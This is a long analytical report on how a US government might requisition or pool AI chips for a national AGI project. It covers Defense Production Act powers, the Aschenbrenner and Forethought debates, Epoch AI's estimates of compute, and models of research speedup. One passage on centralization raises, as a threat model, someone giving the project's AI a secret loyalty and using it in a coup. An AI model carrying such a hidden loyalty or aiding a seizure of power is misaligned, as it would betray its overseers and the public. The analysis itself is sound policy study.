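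In late January 2024, the White House said that the Commerce Department had used the Defense Production Act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful AI systems. In September, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It expected the rule to apply to no more than fifteen companies.

Republican politicians and free-market groups objected that Congress had written the Act to get goods produced in an emergency, not to supervise the development of a commercial product. They also feared that mandatory reporting would lead to licensing. The first objection has some force, because Biden was not trying to buy anything from these companies. But section 705 expressly allows studies of how well American industry can support national defence, and it is difficult to study AI without asking companies what their models can do. A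 single survey would have been easy to defend, but continuing reports on safety tests went further, and no court ruled on whether section 705 authorised them.

The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal the order, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The Bureau never finalized its proposed rule. The revocation left the underlying statute in place. Officials planning to allocate computing power would probably begin with a section 705 survey, since they would first need to know where the capacity is.

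### Buying chips for a public cloud

Dodge (2024), in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, proposed that a federal agency buy AI chips in peacetime and run them as a cloud service, at first mainly for the government and later perhaps for anyone. His main worry was monopoly. A few companies control cloud computing and can charge start-ups and researchers more than some of them can afford.

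Under Title III the president can buy an "industrial resource" or a "critical technology item" for government use or resale. Dodge argued that AI chips probably qualify as one or the other. He noted that Congress had added critical infrastructure to the definition of national defence in 2003, partly on the basis of a commission's report that counted computing equipment as critical. The president would normally have to find that the chips are needed for defence, that the country would not get enough of them otherwise, and that buying them is the most cost-effective and practical option. Congress must also approve purchases above $50 million. But the president can waive these requirements in a national emergency, or if a shortage would severely impair national defence, and presidents often do.

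Dodge would then use Title I to put the government ahead of other buyers. He wrote that the president would first have to make the two findings about scarcity and hardship. However, an ordinary rated order for chips would not need them. His argument from renewable energy is weaker. The Act favours renewable sources, and AI can help choose sites for wind farms, but few judges would accept that as the reason for buying a data centre full of chips.

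Spending limits kept the plan small. The fund that pays for Title III purchases could hold no more than $750 million, apart from the current year's appropriation. That would buy 25,000 H100s at $30,000 each, a tenth of the computing power in the imagined fleet, and leave nothing for buildings, networks or electricity. The $50 million limit would allow fewer than 1,700 H100s. Dodge asked Congress to raise both limits, or at least to approve several hundred million dollars for chips. Congress had previously made exceptions for beryllium and radiation-resistant electronics. Even with these changes, the cloud would suit university researchers better than a national AI project.

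Under this plan, a rated order to Nvidia would delay deliveries to whoever was next in the queue, but nobody would lose a machine already running. Dodge acknowledged that the delay could displace important private uses. The delayed company would probably get no compensation, just as Omnia got none for its steel. But it would have time to warn its customers or rent capacity elsewhere, unlike a company that lost 30,000 working chips overnight.

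### Leopold Aschenbrenner's Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays. One of them, *IV. The Project*, contains the best-known forecast of a national AI project. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would be running some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at virtually any mental task. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to follow soon afterwards.

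Aschenbrenner expected AI agents to be automating software engineering and other office work by 2027 or 2028, and then AI research. He thought superintelligence would make existing weapons obsolete, so a lead of a few months might decide a war. He also thought that startups could not keep such a technology from Chinese spies, and that nobody should trust their chief executives with so much military power. He expected the US government to respond as it had to Covid, late and clumsily but on an enormous scale. In the spring of 2020, Congress appropriated more than a tenth of GDP within weeks of politicians telling people not to worry.

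Aschenbrenner called his main claim descriptive, but he spent most of the essay arguing that the project was also necessary. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, in The New Atlantis, describes him as both calling for a new Manhattan Project and expecting one. The two claims need different evidence, because politicians might well start such a project even if it were a mistake. His comparison with Covid supports only the prediction that they will start one.

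Aschenbrenner did not think the government would have to own the companies. He imagined a joint venture between cloud providers, AI companies and the government, perhaps arranged through defence contracts, with the companies merging more or less "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for trillions of dollars' worth of chips and power. He did not say what would happen if a company refused. But a Congress willing to spend that much might also pass a new requisition law, and then the limits of Title I would matter very little.

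He wanted the project to "use every GPU we can find", but most of the chips he had in mind did not yet exist. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, another essay in the series, he projected that the largest training cluster would contain around 10 million H100-equivalents by 2028 and 100 million by 2030. The 2030 cluster would draw more than 20% of current American electricity production. The imagined fleet would supply only 2.5% of the 2028 cluster. He estimated that the AI chips made in 2024 would almost be enough for the 2028 cluster if they were all in one place, and he expected companies to use a large share of the world's chips for inference. But he did not work out which customers would lose their service or how much computing power the project would gain. Epoch AI first estimated in 2025 how much such a project could gather.

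Two of Aschenbrenner's other points strengthen the case for taking serving fleets. He thought electricity was a tighter constraint than chips, and wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminium smelters for their power contracts. If he was right, a working data centre is worth taking for its grid connection as well as its chips. He also expected AI to do most of the research. According to *Situational Awareness Summarized*, he thought a few more years of growth in computing power would be enough for up to 100 million "human-equivalent" researchers. Running those researchers would require inference, so the project would have a use for serving chips even if it had enough training capacity.

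Some critics accepted his technical forecasts but rejected his conclusion. Armies can't fight without electricity, steel and jet engines, yet private companies supply all of them, and governments are often not the largest customers. The military keeps the last few steps of making a bomber secret and leaves most of the supply chain alone. These critics considered nuclear weapons a poor model for AI because they are an exception to this pattern. If AI becomes a general input that thousands of businesses combine with their own data and tools, they argued, the government can buy it as it buys electricity.

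Aschenbrenner's supporters replied that a spy who steals a trained model gets nearly everything the training cluster produced, whereas a spy who steals knowledge of steelmaking still needs a steel mill. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. That is a good reason to vet staff and guard data centres, but a much weaker reason to requisition chips, because the government could post soldiers outside a data centre without interrupting service to its customers.

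The government might also act too late, because officials may not be alarmed enough until several companies have the chips and knowledge to build equally dangerous systems. Taking over the leading company at that point might gain the government a year at most. Aschenbrenner warned that late intervention would be chaotic and might come after the most important secrets had been stolen, so he wanted the project to start a couple of years before the crisis. But few presidents would take working chips from businesses and hospitals because experts expected a crisis in two years.

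### Control by degrees

A competing forecast from 2024 uses the term "soft nationalization". It starts from much the same premises: American companies lead in AI, AI will affect the balance of military power, and the government will want to protect its lead. But it predicts that Washington will tighten its control gradually and take full ownership only as a last resort. Some of the companies involved are worth more than a trillion dollars and have built AI into most of their other products. Buying them would be extremely expensive, and separating their AI laboratories would damage what remained. Milder measures would usually give the government what it needed. The forecast explicitly does not recommend any of these measures.

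The measures for computing power range from compulsory reports, through export controls, usage caps and permits, to a central body that allocates large amounts of capacity, and finally to nationalizing some or all of the major clusters. Requisitioning a serving fleet would therefore come near the end of this range. The measures also include buying shares, an idea that returned in 2026 in proposals for public stakes in AI companies. In one scenario, American intelligence discovers in 2029 that China is building swarms of autonomous drones, and the US government responds by requiring permits for advanced chips and taking seats on company boards. It fully takes over only one company, a biotechnology startup, in 2035, after the startup's AI makes it easy to design lethal viruses.

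This is a more believable account of how governments behave than Aschenbrenner's. The gold-mine order of 1942 and the mask negotiations of 2020 suggest that officials try to get what they want without taking ownership. But the term covers so much that almost nothing could prove the forecast wrong. One early reader objected that ordinary government contracts and some kinds of oversight hardly amount to any kind of nationalization, and its proponents agreed. Gradual escalation also takes time. In August 1917 the Emergency Fleet Corporation went straight to requisition because it needed ships at once, and a government in the first week of a war over Taiwan might do the same with chips.

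### The commission's call for a race

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, published its annual report on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations was that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Aschenbrenner had mainly claimed to predict such a project, but the commission recommended it. The commission also wanted Congress to authorise multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, but did not say how much to spend or on what.

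The commission's case for urgency was weak. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes its statement that the two countries are "neck and neck", and that which one leads depends on the technology. That statement covers critical and emerging technologies in general, so it is little evidence of who is ahead in AGI, or of whether China is trying to build it. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, argued that the first country to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the balance of power. Critics replied that the report gave little evidence of a Chinese race to AGI, and that racing was about the least safe way to develop such a technology.

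The commission also wanted the defence secretary to give a DX rating, the highest priority, to items in the AI supply chain. This part of the plan is the most likely to affect serving fleets. If the project ordered time on 30,000 chips, its order would come ahead of even the Pentagon's routine DO orders, so the project could displace customers without seizing anything. The rating would work for one project with a clear list of needs. But if officials gave it to every participating AI company, those companies would all place top-rated orders for the same scarce chips, and the ratings would fail as the A-1 ratings did in 1941.

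### One Western project or several

Forethought, a research organisation, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) two weeks later. It asked what would change if the Western AI companies merged their efforts, without predicting or advocating a single project. Its best guess was that merging would probably make things worse, mainly by concentrating too much power. Forethought stressed its uncertainty and said that readers should not be very confident that centralization would be good.

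The best argument for a merger is that pooling computing power might increase America's lead over China. If the United States would otherwise reach AGI six months ahead, and pooling stretched that lead to a year, the merged project could spend much of the year checking whether its systems were safe before building anything more powerful. Separate companies would find this harder, because the first to pause would fall behind the others.

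But China might respond by pooling its own chips, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The American lead could then be no longer than before, and pausing for safety checks would be awkward for a project that politicians had founded to beat China. Forethought conceded that China might have too few chips to keep up, in which case the merger would work as its supporters hope. Aschenbrenner thought China would probably start a formidable programme whatever the United States did. If so, an American project would provoke China less than it seems to, though announcing it openly could still make the Chinese programme larger.

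Losing competition has both benefits and drawbacks. Rival companies have reasons to cut corners, but they also examine each other's models, publish safety research to look responsible and try different technical ideas. Forethought thinks regulation could restrain the worst of the racing while keeping several companies. Aschenbrenner argues in his essay that regulators move too slowly for a year in which the facts change every week, and that such a year would be more like fighting a war. He may be right, but it's not obvious that a newly merged government project would move any faster.

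Critics of centralization also doubt that anyone would manage the merged project well. An AI company's progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to debug training runs. Suppose four companies have 100,000 research chips each, and the best-run company gets twice as much out of each chip as the merged project would. The project would have four times as many chips as that company but make only twice the progress, even if each added chip were as useful as the last. Putting the best company's managers in charge might help, but the other three companies would probably resist.

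Aschenbrenner argued that startups would handle superintelligence even worse than the government would. He acknowledged the government's slow start on nuclear research, when the physicist Enrico Fermi got only $6,000 for his early work on nuclear reactions. Leo Szilard, another physicist, thought official slowness had delayed the atomic bomb by at least a year. The Manhattan Project also had money that nobody else would have spent on a bomb. At its peak it cost 0.4% of American GDP, or about $100 billion a year at today's scale. The New Atlantis notes that this is roughly the yearly investment committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre programme with its partners. Private investors are already funding AI on that scale, so a state project would have to add something besides money.

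The most serious objection is that a single project would concentrate power. There would be no rival company with the skill and motive to expose misconduct. Someone could more easily give the project's AI a secret loyalty and use it in a coup. The project would work closely with the president, who would face fewer independent centres of power. Without competitors, the project would also have little commercial reason to sell its best models to anyone else.

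Aschenbrenner thought private control was the greater danger. He argued that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, whereas courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American armed forces. He also noted that AI companies' special governance arrangements had collapsed the first time anyone tested them. This is a strong argument against leaving one company in sole control, but a much weaker one against Forethought's preferred alternative of several companies under public supervision.

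A carefully designed project might reduce the danger. Forethought suggested outside oversight, limits on political lobbying and a duty to let private companies sell access to the models. But it had seen no plan that looked robust enough, and asked what would stop a project from ignoring its own rules once it was powerful. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) assumes that the government has already centralized development. It proposes, among other measures, regular reports to senior officials and keeping open the option of abandoning rapid development if nobody can find a safe way to do it. These rules are sensible but depend on officials being willing to stop a project they have staked their careers on.

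Forethought also disputed that a single project is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of competitors, but not necessarily to one. If AGI cost $100 billion to develop and earned $250 billion, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Antitrust law also works against a monopoly. If one company began to pull far ahead by automating its own research, the government could make it offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, or sell older models to its rivals. The government could also protect its security interests through defence contracts, as it does with aircraft makers.

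The essay treats Western computing power as a single pool, without separating research compute from serving fleets. If the project took only research compute, customers could keep their existing AI services. Taking the serving fleets too might give it about twice as much computing power, assuming that companies split their chips evenly between research and serving, but everyone else would then lose access to AI. The fastest version of the project would therefore also concentrate power the most. Forethought mentions a more limited design, in which the central project does only the initial training and safety testing, then shares models nearly as good as its best with several private companies. Those companies would adapt the models and sell access to them, so they would have to keep their serving fleets.

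## How much computing power a state could gather, as estimated in 2025 and 2026

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five AI developers with the most computing power (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. A government that took only the chips these developers use to run models for users would therefore probably leave most of the world's AI chips untouched. It could gather more computing power by also taking chips that other businesses use, and still more by claiming chips not yet made.

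### The estimate of July 2025

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) asked how large a training run the American government could complete by the end of 2027. They imagined a project that pools private computing power and spends about $244 billion a year, or 0.8% of GDP, the share that went to NASA at the height of the Apollo programme. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project.

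One of the two calculations starts from the budget, a fifth of which goes on things other than hardware. An H100 performs about 22 billion operations a second for each dollar of its price, and the calculation assumes that chips offer 30% better value every year. Three years of spending would then buy the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. If those chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using a number format that doubles that speed, they would perform 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations.

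The other calculation starts from sales. Berg and Ho valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion, based on Nvidia's sales in 2023 and 2024 and written down over four years. They projected that American buyers would add about $230 billion of hardware a year. Together, the existing and added hardware comes to about 27 million H100-equivalents. They estimated that it could perform roughly 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days, though the speed assumptions in the spending calculation would give 1.9 × 10²⁹.

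The main estimate is that a state could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations. That is about 500 times the largest run known at the time, for xAI's Grok 3, and 10,000 times the run that produced GPT-4. On existing trends, companies would have reached this scale about two years after the state.

### How much comes from pooling

Three years of new hardware at $230 billion a year cost $690 billion, so the chips already in the country make up only about an eighth of the total by value. Older chips do less per dollar, so their share of the computing power is even smaller, and new purchases seem to provide almost all of it.

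But the $230 billion a year in Berg and Ho's estimate is roughly what they expected American companies to spend anyway, so they did not assume that the government would get extra chips made. The project reaches 27 million H100-equivalents by replacing every other American buyer for three years, which amounts to pooling the companies' future chips before delivery. The companies would keep their existing fleets but lose the ones they had planned. The obvious legal tool would be a DX-rated order to Nvidia.

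Berg and Ho also estimated the effect of pooling computing power without building power plants faster. Merging the American companies' computing power would give the project four to five times as much as the largest single company has. If the project devoted the same fraction of its chips to its biggest training run as companies do, that run would be larger by the same factor. Training runs had been growing by about that factor every year, so pooling alone would put the project about one year ahead. The gain comes only once, because after the merger the project can grow no faster than the supply of chips. The second year in their headline result presumably comes from putting all 27 million H100-equivalents into one run, which no company with customers would do.

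Private spending has since overtaken the Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts American investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of GDP. Because these companies would be spending nearly three times as much, a government with that budget could no longer expect to get most of the new chips. It would need either far more money or some form of compulsion.

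### Electricity and a war over Taiwan

Berg and Ho estimated that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. This is probably much too low, because it allows only about 270 watts per H100-equivalent. OpenAI's data centres averaged about 1,100 watts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025, based on the power capacity the company has disclosed and Epoch AI's estimate of its chips. Newer chips will use less. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about AI that automates its own research, projects an average of roughly 620 watts by the end of 2027. At that rate the project would need almost 17 gigawatts. Part of the difference may come from Berg and Ho's assumption of 40% utilisation. If they applied it to electricity as well as speed, they underestimated the demand, because a chip that reaches 40% of its top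 speed still draws most of its maximum power.

The error matters most for a single enormous site. Berg and Ho thought that gas plants planned for 2027, with a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, could supply it, but those plants would cover only about half of 17 gigawatts. Their alternative was to enlarge a planned data centre at Abilene in Texas or Homer City in Pennsylvania and take electricity from nearby power stations. They wrote that the government can use the Defense Production Act to requisition the means of generating energy. Without Title II, however, it could only prioritise and allocate electricity. Chips that are already running are unaffected because they already have a power supply.

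A war over Taiwan is a more serious difficulty, because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of the advanced manufacturing that AI chips need. Berg and Ho warn that Nvidia might be unable to supply the hardware in the emergency that prompted the project. War would also give the government a stronger reason to attempt the project. Epoch AI estimates that it takes about two years to upgrade an existing chip factory significantly and four to five to build a new one, so the lost factories could not be replaced quickly. In an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Daniel Carey estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. In such a war, both governments would be left mainly with the chips they already had.

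Berg and Ho also caution that extra demand would push up chip prices, so the budget would buy less. They add that a company has to run smaller experiments before it risks a much larger training run. Many of these have to happen one after another, so a government would still have to wait for them even if it doubled the number of chips overnight. They think this wait may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

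### The stock of chips since then

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, which thinks the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were running. The rest, equivalent to 4 to 8 million, were in transit to data centres or waiting to be installed. A state could take these without interrupting anyone's existing service, though it would disappoint future customers. The chips would be of little use without buildings and power, and the wait for installation is getting shorter. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported that installation took about three months in May 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

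Most of these chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates, partly from customs records, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a similar American share, 75%, in a dataset of large AI clusters. If 72% also holds for chips sold by the end of 2025, American sites had received or would soon receive about 14 million H100-equivalents. That is more than half of what Berg and Ho thought a national project could gather by the end of 2027.

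The world's AI computing capacity recently grew 2.6 times in a year, also according to Epoch AI. If the American stock has kept pace, it passed 27 million H100-equivalents in the second half of 2026, more than a year early. In July 2025, a war over Taiwan would have ruined the project by cutting off future chip deliveries. By late 2026, the existing chips might be enough to reach the same total, but only if the government took them from nearly everyone using them.

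The five largest cloud and internet companies increased their share of AI computing power from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes almost 4 million of these to TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. A government could therefore reach most American chips through a few companies.

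The laboratories that use the chips are a slightly different group:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents used, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
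| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceXAI |

These Epoch AI estimates add up to about 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of the world's running chips if 16 million were in service, or about half if only 12 million were. OpenAI's figure is the firmest because the company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. The figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are much less certain because their parent companies do not say exactly how they divide their chips.

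Google has said that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the rest with other parts of the company, such as the systems that choose which content and advertisements people see. Outside estimates suggest that Meta used about half of its chips for similar systems in mid-2025. Smaller AI developers, companies running freely available models, and researchers in biology and robotics also use large numbers of chips.

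If a government wanted a million H100-equivalents with the least harm to the public, Meta's recommendation systems would be a good source. Meta owned about 2.3 million at the end of 2025, and people could manage for a few months with less carefully chosen videos, though Meta's advertising income would suffer. But these chips are among the hardest for the government to get. Meta has no cloud division, so the exception for a supplier's own use would probably let it refuse an ordinary rated order.

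### Serving customers and doing research

Epoch AI gives a recent figure for the split between research and serving only for OpenAI, which divided its computing power roughly evenly between the two in 2025. Research took a larger share in 2024. The 2025 figure leaves out the chips that Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models through its own cloud. Epoch AI thinks that counting these might raise OpenAI's total by about 25%, or 50% at most. An extra 25% would be about 440,000 H100-equivalents, all serving customers, and would raise the serving share to around 60%.

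Dean's forecast of April 2025 was right about the amount of hardware but wrong about how OpenAI would use it. He expected 18 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that Epoch AI now estimates chip companies had sold. (His unit differs slightly from Epoch AI's and leaves out weak chips.) He expected the leading laboratory to use an average of 1 million during the year, which was also about right, as OpenAI went from about 390,000 to 1.74 million. His figures imply about 1.5 million for xAI at the end of the year, but it had less than half that. His forecast of 40 million worldwide by the end of 2026 now looks low, because the recent rate of growth would bring the total to about 50 million.

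Dean expected the leading laboratory to use 30% of its computing power to serve customers in 2025, but OpenAI actually used about half. A requisition of serving fleets would therefore have gained considerably more than his forecast implied. Dean also thought the share would fall to 13% by the end of 2027, as companies in a race held back their best models and gave the chips to AI agents doing research. So far the share has risen instead. If he is right about 2027, companies will already have moved most of their computing power to research, as a government requisitioning it for research would want. Moving the last 13% would then increase a laboratory's research compute by only about 15%, whereas moving half would double it.

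### Three levels of taking

The table below shows how much computing power the American government could have taken at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents. "Measured" means a company disclosed the figure. "Estimated" means Epoch AI worked it out from sales, power or customs data, or that the figure follows directly from such estimates. "Assumed" marks figures for which no good public data seem to exist, and results that depend on those figures.

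| | OpenAI's serving fleet | Five laboratories' serving fleets | All AI chips on US soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of the data centres | 1.9 GW (measured) | No complete figure | No complete figure |
| Chips running | 1.74 million (estimated) | 6.1 million (estimated) | 12–16 million worldwide (estimated) |
| Share that belongs at this level | 50% (estimated) | 50% (assumed) | 72% (estimated) |
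| Total before deductions | 0.87 million (estimated) | 3.1 million (assumed) | 8.6–11.5 million (estimated) |
| Less sites abroad | 10% (assumed) | 10% (assumed) | Already left out |
| Less chips for hospitals, banks and the military | 20% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) | 20% (assumed) |
| Left for running models | 0.63 million (assumed) | 2.2 million (assumed) | 6.9–9.2 million (assumed) |
| Less clusters without a fast enough network | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) | 50% (assumed) |
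| Left for large training runs | 0.31 million (assumed) | 1.1 million (assumed) | 3.5–4.6 million (assumed) |

The deduction for foreign sites is a guess, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not track where each company's chips are. American cloud companies often build abroad, and about 18% of the world's AI computing power is outside both the United States and China. The American laboratories probably keep a smaller share abroad, since the largest sites Epoch AI describes are in places like Indiana and Tennessee. If OpenAI did have 18% of its serving fleet abroad, about 570,000 H100-equivalents would remain for running models instead of 630,000.

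Nobody seems to have published a count of the chips that serve hospitals, banks or the armed forces. The 20% deduction matches the share for hospitals and grid operators in the earlier example of an allocation order. A hospital's requests usually go to the same servers as everyone else's, so the operator would have to hold back part of the fleet and sort the incoming requests, which might take longer than handing over the other chips. Some military work runs on separate machines, but a government would gain nothing by requisitioning machines that already serve it. Doubling both this deduction and the one for foreign sites would leave about 420,000 H100-equivalents of OpenAI's fleet.

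The network deduction applies only to training, because the chips in a large training run have to exchange results constantly. Dean noted that OpenAI rented from at least three cloud companies in 2024, and thought those companies' data centres were unlikely to have fast enough links between them. The assumption that half the chips are in suitable clusters is probably too high for the third column, which includes many small companies' machines.

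Even the chips left for training could not all work on one model without fast links between sites, though those at smaller sites could still run experiments or AI agents. At the end of 2025, Amazon's campus for Anthropic in Indiana had around 500,000 H100-equivalents. Under Berg and Ho's speed assumptions, a site of that size would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, less than a fiftieth of their headline figure. According to Epoch AI, the campus had grown to about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the summer of 2026, and the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

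The capacity in the first column is more than enough for defence work. The 30,000 Blackwell chips in the running example equal 75,000 H100-equivalents, about an eighth of what remains of OpenAI's serving fleet after the deductions. Even the hypothetical war that needs ten times as much computing as the operation against Iran would take less than that. A government would therefore find it hard to show that it needed every laboratory's serving fleet to run models for the army. Only a national AI project would use that many chips.

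For such a project, the third column supports Berg and Ho's estimate of what pooling could achieve. The 6.9 to 9.2 million H100-equivalents left after the deduction for essential services are four to five times OpenAI's total at the time. But if the laboratories all divided their fleets as OpenAI did, they were already using about 3 million of the chips on American soil for research. Pooling those chips would put them under one management without adding to the country's research compute. Any increase would have to come from everyone else's chips, including those that run recommendation systems and smaller companies' products.

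The pool would also include Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips, which need different software, so engineers would have to adapt a model before it could run on all of them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* warns that the H100-equivalent is an imperfect measure because it relies on paper specifications. Calculation speed matters most for training, whereas writing long answers depends heavily on how fast a chip reads from its memory. By Dean's figures, one Blackwell chip matches 2.5 H100s in calculation speed but only 2.2 in memory speed.

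The figures in the table are out of date. If the American stock grew 2.6 times during 2026, then under the third column 18 to 24 million H100-equivalents would be available for running models at the end of the year. OpenAI seemed likely to quadruple its computing power in the same period. With an even split, it would then have about 3.5 million H100-equivalents serving customers, more than all five laboratories had a year earlier. The capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than the number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that this capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, because newer chips have better memory and faster connections between them. A state that took a serving fleet in late 2026 could therefore run considerably more agents on each H100-equivalent than a year earlier.

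## What the gathered capacity would do to AI research

If the government pooled the American companies' computing power, one project would have about 4.5 times as much as the largest company had. This would be a one-time increase in research compute. Research would probably speed up by much less, because it also depends on people and on waiting for results.

The project could use the added chips for larger training runs, for more experiments, or for more AI agents that do research.

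A larger training run would give the project a one-time improvement in its model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. In its calibration, a model gains about 6.5 points each time its training compute grows 2.7 times, so a run 4.5 times larger would add about 10 points. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The 6.5-point estimate may be too high, because it comes from comparing many different models, and those with more compute often have better algorithms too. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from a few changes that work better at larger scales. A project that could train a much larger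 model might therefore get more out of methods the companies already knew.

AI companies have used most of their research chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on the final training of models it released. Running agents is a newer use. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute running coding agents and similar tools had grown 100-fold in six months, but no company has said how much compute it uses for them.

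### Two models of research speed

In the simplest model, research speed is proportional to compute raised to a power below one. At a power of 0.5, speed rises with the square root of compute, so 4.5 times the chips gives 2.1 times the speed. Each further gain takes more chips than the last, but speed has no upper limit in this model. A project with a hundred times the chips would work ten times as fast.

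That is hard to believe if the number of researchers stays the same. In another model, compute and research labour are poor substitutes. A step of research might take ten days, with five for the chips to run an experiment and five for people to study the result and plan the next one. With 4.5 times the chips, the computing takes 1.1 days and the whole step takes 6.1, so research is 1.6 times as fast. Even with unlimited chips, the researchers would still need their five days, so research could never go more than twice as fast.

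The formula is speed = 2 ÷ (1/C + 1/L), where C is compute and L is research labour, both equal to 1 before the requisition. It gives the two inputs equal weight and has a substitution elasticity of 0.5. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is below one, increasing only one input raises output only up to a limit. If it is exactly one, the formula becomes the square-root model.

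AI agents raise the ceiling because they let chips do some of the researchers' work. Suppose the project runs agents on as many chips as the company originally used for research, and the agents cut the researchers' five days to two and a half. The remaining chips, 3.5 times the original number, do the computing in 1.4 days. The step now takes 3.9 days, so research is 2.5 times as fast, and the ceiling rises from 2 to 4.

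How far the ceiling rises depends on how much of the research AI can do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) models a laboratory with a fixed human staff and a fixed stock of chips running AI researchers. AI can do some tasks and only people can do the rest, but all of them are necessary, so the human tasks eventually limit overall progress. His main estimate of the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61.

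Suppose AI can do half the tasks, and the agents already supply as much labour as the staff. On his formula, 4.5 times as many chips running agents would multiply research output by 1.8, and unlimited chips would multiply it by about 3. If AI can do 80% of the tasks, those figures rise to 2.7 and about 31. A requisition in a year when agents can do most of the tasks would therefore raise research output much more than one today, even if it brought in no more chips.

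### How well chips replace researchers

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure the substitution elasticity directly. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

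One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, meaning that each 1% rise in pay relative to the price of compute came with about 2.6% more research compute per employee. If this estimate is right, compute and labour can easily replace each other, and neither would cap the speed of research.

But to learn something about its next model, a company may have to run an experiment nearly as large as that model. Whitfill and Wu therefore counted how many of these near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of measuring its raw compute. Their estimate of the elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra chips are useless without extra researchers, and vice versa.

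The data can't settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute at every company. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they concede that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate stays well above one if they leave out 2024 or use only DeepMind's figures, but it drops to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. They call that result qualitatively similar, although it is below one. Both of them later worked on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their findings inconclusive.

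Under their second version, a national project that uses 4.5 times the chips to train a model 4.5 times larger can run no more near-frontier experiments than before, because each experiment also needs 4.5 times the chips. The project would have to choose between a bigger model and faster research.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that large experiments matter so much. Over the past decade, training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms have kept improving. Researchers may be able to learn enough from smaller experiments, or stop unpromising ones early. More efficient algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. The paper's best guess for the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, though Forethought describes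 the work as rough and has limited confidence in it.

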